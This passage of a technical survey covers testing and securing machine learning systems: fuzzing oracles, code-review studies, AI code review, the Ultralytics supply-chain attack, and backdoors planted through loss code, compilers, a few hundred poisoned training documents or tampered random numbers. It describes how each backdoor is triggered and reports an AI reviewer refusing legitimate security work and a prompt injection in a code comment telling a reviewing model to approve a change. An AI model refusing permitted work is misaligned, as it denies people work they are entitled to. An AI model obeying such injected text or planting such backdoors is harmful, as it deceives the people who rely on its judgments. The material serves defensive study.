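The choice of oracle probably matters more than the choice of coverage measure, because it determines which failures a fuzzer can report at all.

| Oracle | Failures it misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between models | Mistakes that all the models share | Ambiguous inputs; a correct model that the others outvote |
| A label that should survive a harmless change | Answers that are wrong both before and after | Changes that were not harmless |
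| A numerical error, such as "not a number" | Every wrong answer that is an ordinary number | Very few |
| A judging model | Failures the judge does not recognise | Acceptable answers the judge misreads |

Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely, because different developers build and train most networks independently. Their three digit networks had error rates of 1.67%, 1.41% and 1.04%. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about one picture in 400,000. But networks tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. Lee and Chung found thousands of training pictures that all their robust networks got wrong. Those networks shared a design, though, so they were more alike than most. Sekhon and Fleming saw errors of both kinds when they used disagreement as the oracle, but they give no rate for either.

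Finding disagreements also requires a second model that differs enough from the first. When the training sets of two digit-recognition networks differed by only one image, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, it found one after 257 steps on average.

Metamorphic testing uses the second oracle in the table. The tester needs to know only how the answer should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a certain way, not the right answer for the input itself. For example, slightly blurring a picture of a stop sign should not change its label, and mirroring a picture of a road should turn a left steering command into a right one. In 2018 Tian and colleagues tested driving networks this way, using changes such as blurring and shearing, while measuring neuron coverage.

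The tester has to judge how much blur is harmless and can easily misjudge it. Twenty-eight percent of the attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network got wrong no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class, so those apparent failures were false alarms. The share would probably be lower for an ordinary network, because an attack can usually fool one with changes that people would not notice.

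Numerical errors are the most trustworthy signal, since no correct classifier should return "not a number" as a score. They are also rare.

When the output is text, another model usually judges it. In TransFuzz, about a third of the alarms that a language model accepted as real bugs were false, even though it reviewed them step by step. This rate may not apply to judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, which is a different task, but it is a reason to measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it.

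### Random changes compared with gradients

Randomly changing an image's pixels reveals few wrong answers because the effects of the changes mostly cancel out. A random change of eight brightness levels per pixel would need about 25 times its usual effect to flip the linear classifier's answer for the stop sign, whereas one gradient step of the same size is enough.

An ordinary fuzzer overcomes such odds by saving partial progress, for example by guessing a file's four header bytes one at a time. Neuron coverage doesn't save progress this way. A picture that lowers the stop sign's score from 0.25 to 0.24 is closer to a failure, but it probably activates the same neurons as before and is too similar for TensorFuzz to keep. A fuzzer could instead keep the pictures with the lowest scores, but it would then be a gradient-free attack, much like Square Attack in AutoAttack, and wouldn't need coverage.

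Fuzzing has an advantage when there is no gradient to follow. Odena and Goodfellow point out that nobody has a good way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number", so a gradient search has no quantity to increase. The same difficulty arises with changes made in discrete steps, such as saving a picture in a compressed format.

Pei and colleagues also argue that gradient attacks are limited to tiny changes because someone has to check larger ones by hand. DeepXplore can make large changes because it uses disagreement as its oracle. This advantage comes from the oracle and the permitted changes, not from neuron coverage. DeepXplore itself follows gradients when it darkens a picture, and would still do so if λ₂ were zero.

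### Generated tests for language models

Automated testing of a language model follows the same loop. A generator, which can be a program or a second language model, writes a test input. The model under test responds, and an oracle decides whether the response is a failure. The generator then uses the results to write the next tests. TensorFuzz included an early version of this loop, which tested a small model that was trained on Shakespeare and wrote text one character at a time. TensorFuzz deleted, added or replaced random characters in the opening text and kept openings that put the model in an unfamiliar internal state.

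Odena and Goodfellow ran TensorFuzz and a random search for 24 hours each to see whether they could make the model repeat a word too often or produce any of ten forbidden words. Both methods caused repetition. TensorFuzz made the model produce six of the forbidden words, and random search made it produce one. This is a small result from a single run of each method, but the oracle was exact because a program can check for a word without judgement.

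Newer generators are guided less by whether an attempt produces unfamiliar internal states and more by how close it came to success. For example, two of the three search methods in the Gemini study measured closeness by the probability that the model would comply.

The number of failures per test can be misleading because many failures may share one cause. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, for example, every successful attack came from a single scenario. A generator that keeps rewording an attack on one weakness will produce hundreds of failures, so testers also need to count distinct failures.

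Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time. Odena and Goodfellow avoided this by resetting the random number generator before every test. In normal use the randomness remains, so a single pass proves little about a rare but serious failure. A failure that occurs 5% of the time has only a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts.

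False positives become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 generated tests, and the judging model flags 90% of real failures but also 2% of acceptable responses.

| Real failures in 10,000 tests | Real failures flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

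The judge is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, a person has to read more than 20 flagged responses to find each real failure, and a developer who reports the flags without checking them would overstate the failure rate by a factor of about 20. The judge also misses one failure in ten, and finding those requires reading responses it didn't flag.

### Retraining on the failures

When a model gives a wrong answer, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so developers usually add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain the model. These inputs need correct labels, which disagreement between models doesn't provide. Pei and colleagues used the majority answer of their three networks as the label, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right.

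DeepXplore added 100 of its generated pictures to the 60,000 training digits and trained each of the three networks for five more epochs. Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points more than with the same number of random pictures or adversarial examples. The effect is surprisingly large for so few pictures, and the networks were small. The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the networks became harder to attack.

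Dong and colleagues point out that a retrained network can differ considerably from the original. It may get the reported pictures right but make new mistakes elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, they found that robustness tended to improve more when the retrained network preserved more of the original's correct answers. Developers would be wise to rerun all their earlier tests after retraining, and to hold back some of the failures the fuzzer found to check the repair on inputs not used in training.

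A repair may also not work against other kinds of change. Yan and colleagues found that adversarial training with gradient attacks did not fix the failures that coverage-driven methods uncovered. They suspected this was because coverage-driven methods could make changes that gradient attacks cannot. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* tests this explanation by restricting both kinds of method to changes that have gradients. Adversarial training still did not repair the failures, so the explanation cannot fully account for them. The deepfake detectors that Serrano and colleagues trained had a similar problem when tested on pictures from another dataset.

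Coverage-driven methods can be worth running even if they find fewer failures than gradient attacks, because adversarial training would not fix some of the failures they find. Testers may be able to get the same benefit with less effort by varying the kinds of change directly, using blur, lighting and dirt as well as small changes to pixels, without measuring neuron coverage.

Failures can also help developers find faulty training data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 9s in a set of training digits as 1s, then trained one network on the altered data and another on the original. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as 9s and the other network classified as 1s, then searched the training data for the most similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. The method requires a second network trained on clean data, which a developer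 who suspects poisoning may well not have.

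## Code review and the flaws reviewers find

A code reviewer reads a change and tries to predict what could go wrong, whereas an engineer using fuzzing starts with a failure and looks for its cause. Most projects review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that the reviewer sees line by line, with the old code beside the new. After approval, someone with permission merges the change into the project's main code.

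Code review needs no harness and can find bugs where a fuzzer does not work, such as the scikit-learn bug from the steered-fuzzing study, but the reviewer has to recognise the mistake.

### What stricter review can mean

Advice to review code more strictly can refer to several different measures. The table gives an example of each for the road sign service.

| Measure | What it requires | What it could stop | What it leaves open |
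| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second reviewer | Two people other than the author must approve a change | A missing size check that the first reader overlooked | Mistakes that neither reader recognises |
| Security checklist | The reviewer answers set questions, such as whether the code checks every size it reads from a file | Known mistakes that a hurried reader forgets to look for | Anything not on the list |
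| Static analysis before merging | A tool searches the change for known patterns of error and blocks the merge if it finds one | A call to an unsafe loading function | Errors in logic that match no pattern |
| Protected build scripts | Only named people may approve changes to the scripts that test, build and release the software | A new line that adds outside code to each release | Flaws already in the scripts |
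| Pinned and signed dependencies | The project fixes the exact version of every outside package and checks its signature | The automatic installation of a malicious new version | Flaws in the version it has fixed |

A second reviewer and a checklist are meant to help people notice more flaws. Protected build scripts and pinned dependencies limit the ways code can reach users without anyone on the project reading it.

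### How many planted flaws reviewers find

Researchers can measure detection by planting a flaw in code and counting how many reviewers report it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Most of them (105) had at least three years of professional experience. The instructions did not mention security.

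Eighty participants reviewed code that copied a user's text straight into a database query. This allows SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the user types part of a database command where the program expects a name or number. Fifty-two of the 80 (65%) reported the flaw. The other 66 participants reviewed a program that let employees buy extra days of holiday without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money. Only 14 (21%) reported this flaw, although both flaws result from a missing check on the input.

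Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. That left 45 of the 66 (68%) who never found the negative number.

The result for the negative number is more worrying for machine learning libraries, because many of the crashes that fuzzers find in them also come from arguments that the code should have rejected. The experiment did not use library code, but it suggests that reviewers would miss many flaws of this kind.

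In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested whether instructions help reviewers find flaws. They asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that register users for a web service. The code had two planted flaws: it could write users' private data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both.

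| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with seven items chosen for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The published table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

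Simply asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the detection rate, averaged over both flaws, from 12% to 54%, an increase by a factor of about four and a half. The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The checklists provided no significant additional benefit, even the short one limited to items relevant to the change. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Checklists may also help some reviewers more than others. In a 70-person study by Wurzel Gonçalves, reported in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, a step-by-step checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code but did not help with a complex task.

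The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Several uninstructed reviewers had focused on things other than security, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. The only one who noticed the log flaw worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs.

The effect might not last, because the participants read the instruction once, just before a single review, and a developer who sees the same sentence on every pull request may stop noticing it. The sample was also self-selected, since 522 people opened the experiment and only 150 produced usable results.

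Reviewers miss flaws even when their only task is to find security problems. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as a sign that reviewers are relatively ineffective at this. In it, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer who finds many flaws may also leave others with many false reports to check.

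Experiments can exaggerate or understate what happens in a real project, where reviewers know the code and have more at stake. But Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied the Chromium OS project, note that many open-source projects with mandatory review still have large numbers of vulnerabilities after release. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concern possible security flaws. That figure is not a detection rate, because most changes may have no security flaw to report.

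### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer finds a certain flaw with probability 0.4. If two reviewers work independently, both miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the second reviewer raises the chance of detection from 40% to 64%. A third would raise it to 78%.

Reviewers who share blind spots do worse than this. Suppose that half of all flaws are of a familiar kind, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.7, and the other half are unfamiliar, which each finds with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but two reviewers now miss a flaw with probability

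$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2) = 0.45.$$

In general, if $p$ is the probability that a reviewer finds a flaw and it varies from one flaw to another, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = (1-\bar{p})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is its variance. In the example, the variance of 0.09 accounts for the difference between 0.36 and 0.45. A second reviewer therefore adds most when that person knows about different things from the first.

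The holiday experiment shows how much the type of flaw can matter. At its detection rates, and assuming reviewers work independently, a second reviewer would cut the chance of missing the SQL injection from 35% to 12%. The chance of missing the negative number would fall only from 79% to 62%.

Asking one reviewer to look for security problems can be more effective than adding a second reviewer. Based on the figures in *Less is More*, two independent reviewers without security instructions would find the log flaw 6% of the time and the MD5 flaw 38% of the time. One reviewer asked to look for security problems would find them 46% and 61% of the time.

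### Flaws that are visible in machine learning code

Reviewers can find some flaws in machine learning code by reading the change. In the sign service, a reviewer can see the missing size check in the parser, or a script that opens a downloaded model with a loader that will run any code the file contains. These are ordinary security mistakes, and static analysis can find some of them too.

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, collected 3,049 vulnerabilities from five projects: 2,154 in TensorFlow, 563 in OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras. Keras had vulnerabilities even though it was written entirely in Python, with no C or C++, the languages in which most memory errors arise.

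Like CVE counts, these totals depend partly on how each project keeps its records. Lai and colleagues used 443 official CVE entries and also searched the projects' change records for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validation", then checked the results by hand. A project whose developers describe their fixes in these words will have a higher count. Of the five, only TensorFlow published its own security advisories, which may partly explain its large share.

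### Wrong results from code that looks right

Many other defects never cause a crash or give an attacker a way in. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes from 2024 in two libraries for language models. Hugging Face's Transformers loads, trains and runs models, and vLLM specialises in running them quickly.

| | Transformers | vLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixes examined | 230 | 83 |
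| Crash | 56.5% | 47.0% |
| Wrong or unexpected result without a crash | 36.5% | 43.4% |
| Poor performance | 3.9% | 7.2% |

The most common cause of bugs was misuse of an interface, such as calling a function with unsuitable arguments. By the study's counts, this caused 32% of the bugs in Transformers and 48% of those in vLLM. Such mistakes are hard to see in a pull request because the changed line may be wrong only in combination with a function defined in another file.

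One vLLM bug could make the model produce incorrect text when the maximum input length was not a multiple of the size of the memory blocks that held the input. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to notice that the two settings depended on each other, and a test with round numbers would have passed.

Errors in the loss can look even more harmless. When a batch of training data is too large for a graphics card's memory, the training code processes it in parts and combines the gradients before it adjusts the weights. Jiang and colleagues report that several libraries did this incorrectly, which silently damaged the training of many models over several years.

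An invented example illustrates how easily this can happen. One part of a batch contains 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and the other contains 10 tokens with an average loss of 4.0. The correct average over all 110 tokens is

$$\frac{100 \times 2.0 + 10 \times 4.0}{110} \approx 2.18.$$

Code that averages the two averages gets 3.0 instead and gives each token in the short part ten times as much influence as one in the long part. A line that takes the mean of the parts looks reasonable, and it is correct when all the parts have the same length. The model still trains and its loss still falls, so the developers see no sign of the error.

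Changing a single word in the code, from "float32" to "float16", can lose precision. Just above 1, 16-bit numbers are spaced about 0.001 apart. If a training step adds 0.0004 to a weight of 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0. After 1,000 such steps, the weight should be 1.4 but is still 1.0. To catch this, a reviewer would need to know the typical size of the weight adjustments, which the pull request does not show.

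Data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training, is even harder to see. Suppose users of the sign service often take several photographs of the same sign within a few seconds. A script that randomly divides the photographs into training and test sets will put near-copies of many training photographs in the test set. The measured accuracy will be too high, even though every line of the script does what its author intended. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to know how people took the photographs.

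A reviewer can still ask for evidence that reading alone cannot supply. For the loss, this could be a test that processes the same batch whole and in unequal parts, then checks that the gradients agree within a tolerance. For the photographs, it could be a count of signs that appear in both sets. Such tests are often missing. Of the bugs that existing tests did not catch, Jiang and colleagues attributed 42% to inadequate test cases, 32% to the lack of any test that ran the relevant code, and 26% to weak oracles.

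These studies cover only bugs that developers later found and fixed, so they cannot show how many bugs review had already stopped or how many silent ones remain in the libraries.

### How a malicious release can avoid review

In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into Ultralytics, a Python package that detects objects in pictures, without having to persuade a reviewer to accept the code.

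Like many projects, Ultralytics ran automated scripts whenever someone opened a pull request. One script inserted the name of the contributor's branch (the separate copy of the code that contains the proposed change) into a command. The attacker opened pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and the project's system ran those commands. This let the attacker tamper with stored files that the release process later reused. The next release of the package included a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

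The script ran before anyone had decided whether to accept the pull request, so review played no part at the decisive step. A more careful reading of the main source code would not have revealed the miner either, because it was only in the published package. A reviewer's best chance came earlier, when the project adopted a script that put text from strangers into a command. This is the same kind of mistake as the SQL injection that 65% of the reviewers found, but it was in a file that people may well read less carefully than the program itself.

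A few days later, the attacker used a stolen access token to publish two more malicious versions, which bypassed the project's build process. A second reviewer for each pull request would not have stopped either pair of releases.

Pinning an earlier version would have protected users who did not upgrade during the attack. Checking where a package was built could have exposed the later two releases, which did not come from the project's own build system, but it would have helped less with the first two, which did.

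### Review by AI systems

Language models can now review each pull request and comment on it as a person would. They can also search a whole existing project for vulnerabilities, which is how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the old FFmpeg flaw.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of Mythos Preview at work. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites and applications, ran the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories. It found that simply asking a coding agent to look for vulnerabilities did not work well. One session on a project of 100,000 lines could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might target.

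Cloudflare therefore divided the work among many agents:

1. One agent reads the project and describes its parts, including where outside data enters.
2. About 50 agents at a time each look for one type of attack in one area, and can write and run code to test their suspicions.
3. A separate agent, with different instructions, tries to disprove each finding.
4. The system merges findings that have the same cause.
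5. For a flaw in a shared library, further agents check whether an attacker's input can reach it through the programs that use the library.

Cloudflare considers the fifth step the most important. It determines whether an attacker can reach the flaw, which fuzzing a library does not show.

False alarms were a persistent problem. According to Cloudflare, models that look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and their tentative findings far outnumber the solid ones. False alarms were more common in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves. The agent that tried to disprove findings removed many false alarms, and Mythos Preview produced fewer vague reports than earlier models. Mythos Preview could also often write a program that demonstrated the flaw, which saved engineers much of the work of checking whether a report was real.

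Cloudflare does not report how many vulnerabilities were confirmed, the share of false alarms or how many known flaws the system missed. Its account is good evidence that an experienced security team found the tool useful on real code, but it cannot support a comparison with human reviewers. Cloudflare also had early access to the model through Anthropic's programme and sells products that protect applications from attack.

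Cloudflare also observed problems that matter to anyone who wants to let a model approve code changes. Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work, then agreed to do it after an irrelevant change to the project's environment. When Cloudflare let the model write its own repairs, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in a code comment, telling the model that reviews the pull request to approve it.

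### More code for each reviewer

AI systems also write much of the code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

The company reached the goal after ten months. By then the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI had written about 90% of them by the company's own labels. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

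The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. The table applies them to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025. The figures are approximate.

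| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the third row does not show how many approved without reading. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Most of the extra reviewing was therefore approval without comment, which leaves the least evidence of attention.

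He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These measures would detect a change that quickly broke something, but they are poorly suited to detecting security flaws. A missing check can remain harmless until an attacker exploits it, and a silent bug can stay in a library for years. The study did not measure whether the AI reviewers found the flaws that people would have found.

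After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues suggest that work was piling up for reviewers. Late in the study, the company began letting some pull requests through after an AI review and automatic approval.

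This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so review may change more slowly elsewhere. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. In the sign service, the file parser, the build scripts and the loss calculation would be poor choices for this exemption, because an error in any of them could pass the usual tests and go unnoticed for a long time.

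## Flaws in data and weights that code review cannot see

Even if the sign service's engineers have reviewed every line of their own code and found nothing wrong, the service can still misread signs whenever an attacker wants. Its behaviour also depends on downloaded files, a compiler somebody else wrote, photographs nobody has checked individually, and the random numbers used in training. A pull request may name one of these things, but it doesn't show the contents.

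### Model files that run code

Many publishers distribute their models as pickle files. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others fetch a function by name and call it, which legitimate files need in order to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use the second kind to run commands on the engineers' machine as soon as they load the model.

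In 2022 Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, introduced safetensors, a safer file format that leaves out executable instructions. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), a safetensors file has a simple header followed by data, so loading it can't run code. But converting a model to safetensors doesn't change what its weights do, so a backdoored sign classifier is still backdoored afterwards.

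Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). The publishers of these models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one file had 7.2 million downloads a month. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place.

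A reviewer can at least ask for a safer loader, such as PyTorch's restricted loader, which permits only approved functions. Few developers have adopted it, because it may not load the models they need. Qin, Li and colleagues report that PickleBall, a more flexible restricted loader, still rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

### Loss code that teaches a second task

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. Their code computes the ordinary loss, then adds a trigger to copies of the training inputs, gives the copies the attacker's labels, computes a second loss and returns a mixture of the two. The rest of the training code works as usual and reduces both losses. The attacker never sees the training data or the finished model, and reviewing the data would reveal nothing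 because the poisoned copies exist only while training runs.

| Main task | Trigger | Main accuracy, without and with the backdoor | Accuracy on the attacker's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| Count faces | One pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

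In the face-counting example, the trigger made the model identify four particular people instead of counting. Anyone who mentioned Ed Wood would activate the film-review backdoor, so an attacker didn't need to alter any input.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss all four. The tests in three popular PyTorch projects would also have missed the altered code, because they checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say careful inspection can find such code, and a loss function that creates new inputs should make a reviewer suspicious. But loss code in large projects is often complicated and specific to one model, and reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues missed simpler flaws in much shorter programs.

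### A backdoor added by the compiler

Engineers may use a compiler to translate a model into fast machine code for a particular chip before they deploy it. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a widely used compiler so that it added to each model a small check for a secret pattern in the input. If the pattern is present, the compiled model returns the attacker's answer. The model's training data, weights and source code are all clean, because the backdoor doesn't exist until compilation.

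The attack succeeded every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs. Its image trigger slightly changes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colours. Each of the 300 values either matches a reference value or doesn't, so there are $2^{300}$ possible patterns, far too many for a tester to try. The text trigger depends on the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". With nine possible spacings each, there are about 4.8 million patterns, and the chosen one did not occur in Wikipedia.

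Whether code review helps depends on how the attacker reaches the compiler. If the attacker contributes malicious code to an open-source compiler, a reviewer reading line by line could notice it. Clifford and colleagues expect static analysis to miss it, because it contains no memory error or other unsafe operation. Engineers who download a compiler without its source code, or a model that somebody else compiled, can inspect only machine code. In one language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines of decompiled code to a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues judged that an inspector would need to know about the attack already to find it.

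Another defence is to run the compiled model twice, once with slight noise added to the input, and see whether the answers differ. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that still works despite the noise.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Language models learn from billions of words, mostly from the public web, where an attacker can publish. Researchers used to describe the attacker's share of the training data as a percentage, which made large models look safer because the same percentage of a larger dataset requires more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents matters much more than the percentage. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

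The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

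The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held for more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack success rate.

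These results don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial model. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at this stage survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A lasting or complicated backdoor may therefore need more than 250 pages. The evidence that a larger dataset gives little protection is still strong, because the result held across model sizes and at two stages of training.

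### Tampered order and random numbers

An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without changing any training example. Clifford and colleagues describe earlier work that did this by altering only the order in which a model saw clean photographs, so reviewing the photographs would not reveal the backdoor. The attack succeeded 45.1% of the time on average, with results ranging from 16.2% to 91.0%.

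Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that tampering with random numbers can produce a backdoor that no practical test will detect. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company trains an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

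"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let $h$ be a model from the honest training procedure, $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor, and $D$ any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligibly small. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The test therefore flags honest and backdoored models almost equally often. In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only send inputs to the model and observe its answers. In the white-box version, the tester also sees all the weights and the training data.

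#### The black-box construction

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the loan model. The checker treats some digits of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer.

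Without the secret key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the altered and original models disagree. Seeing some of the company's altered applications doesn't help the bank forge another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, and much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, an expert who inspects the weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction doesn't hide it.

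#### The white-box construction

The white-box construction applies to a particular kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. It calculates

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

and approves the loan if the result is positive. Honest training draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and never changes them. It learns only the weights $w_i$.

The company draws the random numbers from a different distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term. For example, terms of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 become about −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, so the total changes from 0.4 to about −0.4 and the decision flips. The company can otherwise follow the agreed training procedure on the bank's own data.

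Recognising the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and use them to design encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple random network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. That proof rests on a different assumption, that a faint pattern in random data is hard to find. The key for the Fourier version is easier to steal than a signing key, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

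#### What the proofs leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is correct in the sense that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor, but they expect existing statistical tests to catch many backdoors that come from poisoned data.

The white-box proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer whose random features stay fixed. Most networks start with random weights and then change all of them by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive this training. They call the result a proof of concept, and it depends on widely accepted but unproven assumptions.

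The result limits the robustness certificates described earlier. An efficient method that issues only correct certificates can't certify the backdoored model against changes as large as the secret key. If it certified the honest model, it would distinguish the two models, which the proof rules out. So it must almost always fail to certify the honest model too, even if that model is robust.

A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a form of randomised smoothing blocks any trigger much smaller than the noise it adds to the input. But the defender has to guess the trigger's size, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Further training is less dependable, because the researchers also show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent cannot change it. However, a developer who noticed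 that fine-tuning had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Records, signatures and repeated training

No inspection of the finished model covers every case, so Clifford and colleagues argue for provenance, meaning reliable records of the data, model design, compiler and hardware that produced the model. The table compares this with other defences.

| Defence | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
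| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-only file format | Code in model files | Every kind of backdoor |
| Digital signing | Replacement of a file after the publisher signed it | Anything that went wrong before signing |
| Provenance records | Data, compilers and files from unknown sources | Malicious content from a trusted source |
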